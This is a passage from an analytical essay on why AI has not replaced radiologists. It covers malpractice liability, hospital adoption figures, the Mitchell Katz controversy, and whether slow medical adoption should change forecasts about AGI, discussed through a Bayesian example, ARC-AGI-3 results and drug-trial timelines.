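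Accuracy doesn't guarantee useful care either. In Bean and colleagues' randomized study of language models and the public, participants also had to decide what kind of care to seek. The models alone got this right 56.3% of the time, but people using them got it right less than 44.2% of the time, according to *The Sisyphean Cycle of Hype and Fear in Medical AI*. Testing the models alone would not have revealed this gap. Reiter notes that the models did well with simulated users, but that real people forget things, get confused and misunderstand. The gap may be much smaller for radiologists, who are trained users.

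### Who is sued when the software is wrong

If a radiologist misses a tumor, the patient can sue the radiologist who signed the report. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of American malpractice payouts, according to Understanding AI, and radiologists are frequent defendants. If no radiologist signs, the hospital, the treating doctor and the software company may all dispute who is responsible. Seth adds in *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* that companies expressly disclaim responsibility for diagnoses. He is a radiologist and an executive at Rad AI, which sells software to radiologists, so he has a commercial interest in them keeping their jobs.

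Insurers also have reason to worry, because a faulty program could make the same mistake in every hospital that uses it, and the claims would arrive together. They can cover many doctors who make unrelated mistakes because only a few claims arrive at a time. Many policies now cover only interpretations that a licensed physician has reviewed, and the insurer Berkley has a clause titled "Absolute AI Exclusion". A hospital that let software sign reports might have to pay for the software's errors itself.

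The company behind IDx-DR addresses liability by promising to reimburse a clinic for damages caused by the program's errors, provided the clinic has followed the FDA's conditions exactly. Other companies could offer the same, but the risk would be much greater for software that reads every kind of scan.

Keeping a radiologist in charge doesn't remove the legal risk either. Research described by AJMC (2026) found that people consider a radiologist who misses a disease more liable if an AI flagged it than if no AI was used. Jurors were more sympathetic to the radiologist if they knew how often the AI was wrong. A radiologist who suspects a false alarm therefore has a legal reason to go along with the AI, or at least to spend longer on the case. The mammography developer recalled a half-hour conversation with the head of IT at a large American hospital organization in which neither of them mentioned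 patients. They discussed how to keep the software's findings out of medical records so that nobody could use them in a lawsuit.

### How much AI hospitals use now

By early 2026 the FDA had cleared about 1,400 AI devices, according to Knowable Magazine. Three-quarters of them, more than 1,000, were for radiology. In 2022, Elton thought three or four applications were in wide use. Many cleared products had yet to succeed commercially when he spoke to Emerj in 2024. About 60% of radiology models are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer.

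Roughly half of American radiologists now use AI in some way, according to Seth, up from 30% in a survey the American College of Radiology published in 2021. Aidoc, one of the largest suppliers, has its software in more than 1,600 hospitals worldwide, according to its chief executive's biography in KFF's *The Business of Health with Chip Kahn*. But in a 2025 survey, only 19% of respondents who had begun testing or using AI in radiology reported a high degree of success.

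None of these figures measures how many applications are in wide use, so they can't directly refute Elton's estimate. In the 2024 interview he still saw "just a few" in wide use, mostly for triage. He also told Emerj that ChatGPT and GPT-4, which can interpret images, had made him reconsider his view that radiology AI was overhyped. He expected large models that could diagnose many conditions and act as a second reader. The number of applications is also becoming a less useful measure, because one FDA-cleared product now checks a single CT scan for 14 conditions.

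### Mitchell Katz and the radiologists

Some hospital leaders think the software is already good enough and regulation is the obstacle. "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment," Mitchell Katz, the head of NYC Health + Hospitals, told a panel in March 2026, if hospitals were ready to take on the regulatory challenge. According to Radiology Business, he proposed a narrower change, in which software would read mammograms first and radiologists would check the abnormal ones. Katz expected "major savings" and better access to screening. Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital with tight finances, said it would be "a game-changer".

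David Lubarsky, the head of Westchester Medical Center Health Network, told the same panel that his system's AI was better than human readers. For women not at high risk, he said, a negative result was wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. That number is so low partly because cancer is rare. If 50 women in 10,000 have breast cancer, a program that called everyone healthy would be wrong only 50 times. To get down to 3, the AI would have to catch about 47 of the 50, which would still be very good. But radiologists would also have to check every healthy woman it flagged, and we can't tell from Lubarsky's figure how many there would be. Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI* reports that he later said others had misrepresented him and that he had meant only low-risk patients with essentially negative scans.

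Radiologists were furious. Mohammed Suhail, who practices in San Diego, told Radiology Business that any attempt at AI-only reading would "immediately result in patient harm and death". That is hard to reconcile with Europe's decision to certify AI-only reading for normal breast screens, though certification doesn't prove safety. His claim is more plausible if Katz's "great deal of radiologists" includes those who read complicated CT and MRI scans, because good results on mammograms are little evidence that AI can read those scans safely.

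Jack Brunner, the head of radiology for Los Angeles County's public health system, questioned the savings in AuntMinnie's *Radiology chief fires back over claim AI could replace radiologists*. He said the county spends less than 1% of its $9.2 billion health budget on radiology labor. Replacing every radiologist would save less than $92 million a year before software costs, and the system expects a deficit of $1.2 billion within four years. Katz's plan would save even less because he would keep radiologists for abnormal scans. But $92 million isn't trivial, and the budget argument doesn't refute Katz's point about access, which matters more where radiologists are scarce.

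Brunner also said that the technology wasn't ready, citing hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and missing infrastructure. He partly agreed with Katz on the law. He expected plaintiffs' lawyers, legislators and lobbying groups to fight any change in the rules, so better software alone would not be enough to put Katz's plan into practice.

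## Does slow adoption in medicine show that powerful AI is far off?

In a March 2022 post, Elton asked whether medicine's slow progress with AI should change anyone's timelines to "existentially dangerous AI", and answered "personally I do not". *AI has yet to take over radiology* reprints that answer without his reasons, but he wrote about the subject several times that year and already doubted that dangerous AI was close.

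In January he had published *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* (2022), an essay on whether the successors of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, could become dangerous mainly by getting bigger. He was skeptical, largely because, as he had argued about medical scans, deep networks interpolate and don't extrapolate. GPT-3 had scored 35% on multiple-choice questions in conceptual physics, where guessing would give 25%. Elton found it hard to believe that a larger version could read about pendulums and work out, as Galileo did, that the time a pendulum takes to swing depends on its length and not its weight. But he thought such a model could be one component of a dangerous system. He also suspected that a completely different design would soon overtake the transformer, the type of network used in GPT-3.

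Some of his evidence was weaker than he thought. He cited an experiment with Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules determine which cells on a grid live or die at each step. Researchers built a network that could in principle represent those rules exactly and trained it on over a million random boards, but it never learned them perfectly. Networks with many times more weights than necessary did better, which arguably supports scaling. One commenter also objected that no network sees nearly enough examples to interpolate between raw inputs. If a network instead interpolates in an internal space it has learned, it isn't clear that interpolation limits it much.

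Elton also made the practical objection that exciting AI demos tend to hit "a brick wall during deployment", which he saw all the time in medical imaging. He had searched for a company making a profit with GPT-3 and found none. For the next year he expected better code completion and small improvements in translation, summaries and video game characters. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In a LessWrong comment in February 2022, he said he had learned to discount demos and benchmarks and to look at what people had deployed. He saw no sign that dangerous AI was imminent, but he thought that could change quickly.

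These writings suggest two reasons why medicine's record didn't change Elton's view, though this is partly guesswork. He had already counted the failures in medical imaging as grounds for doubt, so counting them again in March would have been a mistake. And if a different kind of system was going to replace the current one, the problems with hospital software in 2022 were weak evidence of when the new one would arrive.

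### How far slow adoption should move a forecast

Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to short timelines, say AGI within ten years, and then learns that hospitals are adopting AI slowly. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

$$P(\text{short}\mid\text{slow})=\frac{P(\text{slow}\mid\text{short})\,P(\text{short})}{P(\text{slow}\mid\text{short})\,P(\text{short})+P(\text{slow}\mid\text{long})\,P(\text{long})}$$

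Slow adoption is evidence against short timelines only to the extent that it is more likely under long ones. If the main obstacles are legal and financial, hospitals would probably be slow to adopt AI even if AGI were near. Suppose the probability of slow adoption is 0.7 under short timelines and 0.9 under long ones. If 200 of 1,000 imagined futures have short timelines, adoption is slow in 140 of those and in 720 of the other 800. Observing slow adoption then lowers the probability of short timelines from 20% to 140 in 860, or about 16%.

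The result would change if a deep technical limit caused the slow adoption. If deep learning couldn't cope with anything unfamiliar, that defect would hold back both radiology software and AGI. Slow adoption would then be surprising if AGI were near. If its probability is 0.3 under short timelines and 0.9 under long ones, the chance of short timelines drops to 60 in 780, or about 8%. Someone three-quarters confident in the legal and financial explanation would replace the 0.3 with 0.6 (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3) and get 14%.

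The numbers are invented, but under them Elton's refusal to update looks reasonable, because a fall from 20% to 16% is smaller than the uncertainty in anyone's first guess. Rapid adoption would have been much stronger evidence. With the first set of numbers, it would have raised the chance of short timelines from 20% to 43%, because hospitals would rarely adopt AI quickly if AGI were far away.

### Is radiology typical of other jobs?

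Skeptics of near-term AGI often cite Hinton's forecast about radiologists. The New York Times set it beside Silicon Valley leaders' predictions that AI will surpass people at most cognitive tasks within a few years, and called it "a telling case study". West (2025), in *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, disagreed, arguing that the law, billing rules and malpractice insurance protect radiologists to an unusual degree. He had a language model pick ten radiology products at random, checked each one himself, and found that patients could not legally use any of them without a professional. He also considered Hinton's forecast an offhand remark, and concluded that such remarks by AI researchers "aren't reliable economic forecasts".

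West pointed out that because the supply of radiologists is limited, a fall in demand should lower their pay even if it puts none of them out of work. Their pay has gone up, so there is no sign yet that AI has reduced demand for them.

A commenter called titotal objected that patients were never likely to buy a diagnosis directly from an AI company. More realistically, a hospital would take the scan and send it to software instead of a radiologist. The commenter added that the law may forbid this partly because the software doesn't work well enough, in which case the legal obstacle is evidence of a technical one. West replied that American law also stops shops from giving people glasses without an eye exam by a licensed optometrist, so even a product about as safe as glasses can require a professional. Both have a point. Regulators do respond to evidence, as Europe's certification of software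 for normal breast screens suggests, but they demand far more of it than most employers would.

Another commenter, Nick Laing, thought people underrate how strongly professions will defend themselves, and expected doctors to "double down". If he is right, radiology may be typical for political reasons after all. AI could then become very capable while many professions kept it out, which would protect jobs but wouldn't delay AGI.

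Programming is a good comparison because nobody needs a license to write code. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), some companies now write very little code by hand, and Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, wrote about 90% of its own code. That fits the view that medicine's rules have slowed hospitals' adoption of AI more than the technology's limits have. But programmers can test code in seconds and fix most mistakes easily, while radiologists may not find out for years that they missed an early tumor on a scan. So the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the law and how much is due to medical work being harder and riskier.

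### Normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that change will be slow. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the building of useful products, and adoption, which depends on how fast people and institutions change their habits. They expect adoption to take decades, as it did with electricity. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

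In a passage that Willison, a programmer and blogger, quoted in 2025, Narayanan said radiology had embraced AI enthusiastically and its workforce was growing anyway, although he knew of no task at which radiologists beat AI. He concluded that it may be wrong to think of a job as a bundle of tasks that machines can take over one by one. But many of radiology's tasks still have no good software. Strokes, breast cancer and lung cancer make up a minority of the scans radiologists read, and Works in Progress reports that few products exist for the spine, the thyroid, or the head and neck. Radiologists may be keeping their jobs partly because nobody has automated most of their tasks yet.

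*AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about adoption but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. It argues that slow adoption "tells you about institutions, not about the thing being adopted". That goes too far for medicine. Clinics in Thailand struggled with Google's eye software because it rejected so many of their photographs, which reflected the software's limits as well as conditions in the clinics. The argument works better for AGI, because a company can build a far more capable system while hospitals are still debating the previous one.

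In *My AI Opinions* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander similarly predicts that superhuman AI will probably arrive before human-level AI has finished spreading through the economy. He argues that in many fields AI went from worse than a child to expert level in a few years, and that the distance from an expert to a genius is smaller. He cites chess and Go, where machines needed only a few years to get from beating professionals to beating everyone. But after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, a strong player could still improve a computer's game until about 2013. Radiologists who work with AI may be in a similar period, and it could be long.

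Adoption matters more in some accounts of AI risk than in others. A system that escapes its developer's control could be dangerous before any hospital has bought it. But in June 2022 Elton wrote that he found a gradual rise in AI's power, or slower take-off, more plausible than a sudden one. He liked the general thrust of *What failure looks like*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in which society hands more and more decisions to AI systems and gradually loses the ability to correct them. That danger comes partly from adoption, so cautious institutions would delay it. Medicine is a poor guide to how long the delay would last, since less cautious industries could hand over control much sooner.

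### The ARC test

Elton generally distrusted benchmarks, but in June 2022 he recommended the work of François Chollet, an AI researcher who defined intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently and designed a test, ARC, to measure it. Each puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Memorized answers don't help much because the puzzles are new. Elton thought the test "a good direction" and noted that AI was still far below human level.

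The test has since become harder. The first two versions used fixed puzzles, while ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, puts an AI in unfamiliar interactive environments with no stated rules or goal, so it has to explore to work out what to do (ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*). The best models scored under 1% at the launch, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000, on the standard setup, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep (ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

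In November 2026 its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 (TecStudio, *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas*, 2026). It used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, and on the older ARC-AGI-2 it scored 95.8% (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026). Much smaller teams have caught up on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% with programs that run offline. The winner scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

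In late 2022, Elton had dismissed another success, Meta's Cicero, which played the negotiation game Diplomacy. A team had spent three years on it, using data from 125,300 online games and a special filter to remove nonsense, and he doubted it could cope with even a slight change to the rules. One could make a weaker version of that complaint about the 100% score, because the adapted setup added about 30 points. But the complaint doesn't account for the 70% score on the standard setup, in environments designed to be unfamiliar.

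These results count heavily against what Elton wrote in 2020 and 2022 about the limits of deep learning. He had said that radiologists have a mental model of the body and that deep learning appeared to lack one. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra wrote itself a compact symbolic model of each environment, recording where things were and what each control did. Marcus (2026), one of the best-known critics of deep learning, called the result impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He added that nobody knew how robust the ability was, that success on ARC doesn't prove AGI, and that he expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. The human body is messier than a puzzle, but someone who accepted ARC as a measure of progress toward AGI in 2022 should now expect AGI sooner than they did then.

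### Microsoft's diagnosis study

AI has also improved at diagnosis faster than hospitals have adopted it. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that works toward a diagnosis by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time, against 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it still led by 80% to 47%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

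The study is strong evidence that AI can reason through a difficult case, but much weaker evidence that patients would do better if hospitals used it, because the cases were simulated and a generalist with a very hard case would normally call a specialist. Reiter argues that medicine should expect several good randomized trials before it accepts that a treatment or tool works. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Hype and Fear in Medical AI* reports that only 19 of the 4,609 peer-reviewed papers on language models in clinical medicine published between January 2022 and September 2025 were prospective randomized trials. Doctors therefore have a good reason to wait that has little to do with whether AGI is near.

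### Chess, disease and drug trials

Elton's best argument for gradual change doesn't depend on any limit of deep learning. In June 2022 he responded to an attempt to model how much an AI would gain by making itself more intelligent, arguing that the gains depend on the problem. More computing power brings better play in chess because a computer can simulate the game, but it can't simulate human biology, so people have to run complicated experiments "just to understand one tiny bit" of it. However clever an AI is, it needs people or robots in laboratories to find out whether its ideas about a disease are right.

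Drug development is a good test of this. In his 2020 paper, Elton argued that AI systems that generate molecules don't produce truly novel designs. His example was a much-publicized molecule from the company Insilico Medicine, which the chemists Walters and Murcko had pointed out closely resembled two existing drugs in the system's training data. In September 2026, Insilico gave the first dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI. Phase 3 is usually the last large trial before approval, and the company calls this the first such trial of a drug from generative AI. Reaching this stage shows that an AI-found drug can get through years of testing in people, though it doesn't refute the criticism of the earlier molecule.

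The trial also supports Elton's point about experiments. Its lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well, according to Insilico's announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026). Suppose a company needs four years to find a drug and eight to test it. Even if software found the drug instantly, the company would still need eight years to test it. AI could still help by choosing better candidates. If one in ten drugs that enter human trials now succeeds, raising that to two in ten would double the number of new drugs without shortening any trial.

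Good measurements of how much AI speeds up science are scarce, and one prominent measurement turned out to be worthless. In a 2025 post excerpted by Reletter, Elton wrote that an MIT graduate student's paper on AI and scientific productivity was fake and had had an "outsized impact" on the debate. MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that a confidential review had concluded the paper should be withdrawn from public discourse. Anyone who raised their estimate of AI's effect on science because of the paper should reverse that change, but a bad paper isn't evidence that the effect is small.

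AI has advanced much faster in mathematics, which needs no laboratory. *AI is Not Normal Technology* mentions that an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, and that other systems have proved results that people had worked on for years. This fits Elton's distinction between chess and disease, but it also gives some reason to question his doubt that language models could discover anything that extrapolates.

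The important case for timelines is AI research, which is more like playing chess than studying disease. Researchers can run experiments on computers, without patients or mice, and can often score the results automatically. They still need expensive chips, and training a large model can take months, so the work is slower than having an AI play chess against itself. But an AI could get much better at improving AI in the three or four years that rentosertib needs to reach patients.
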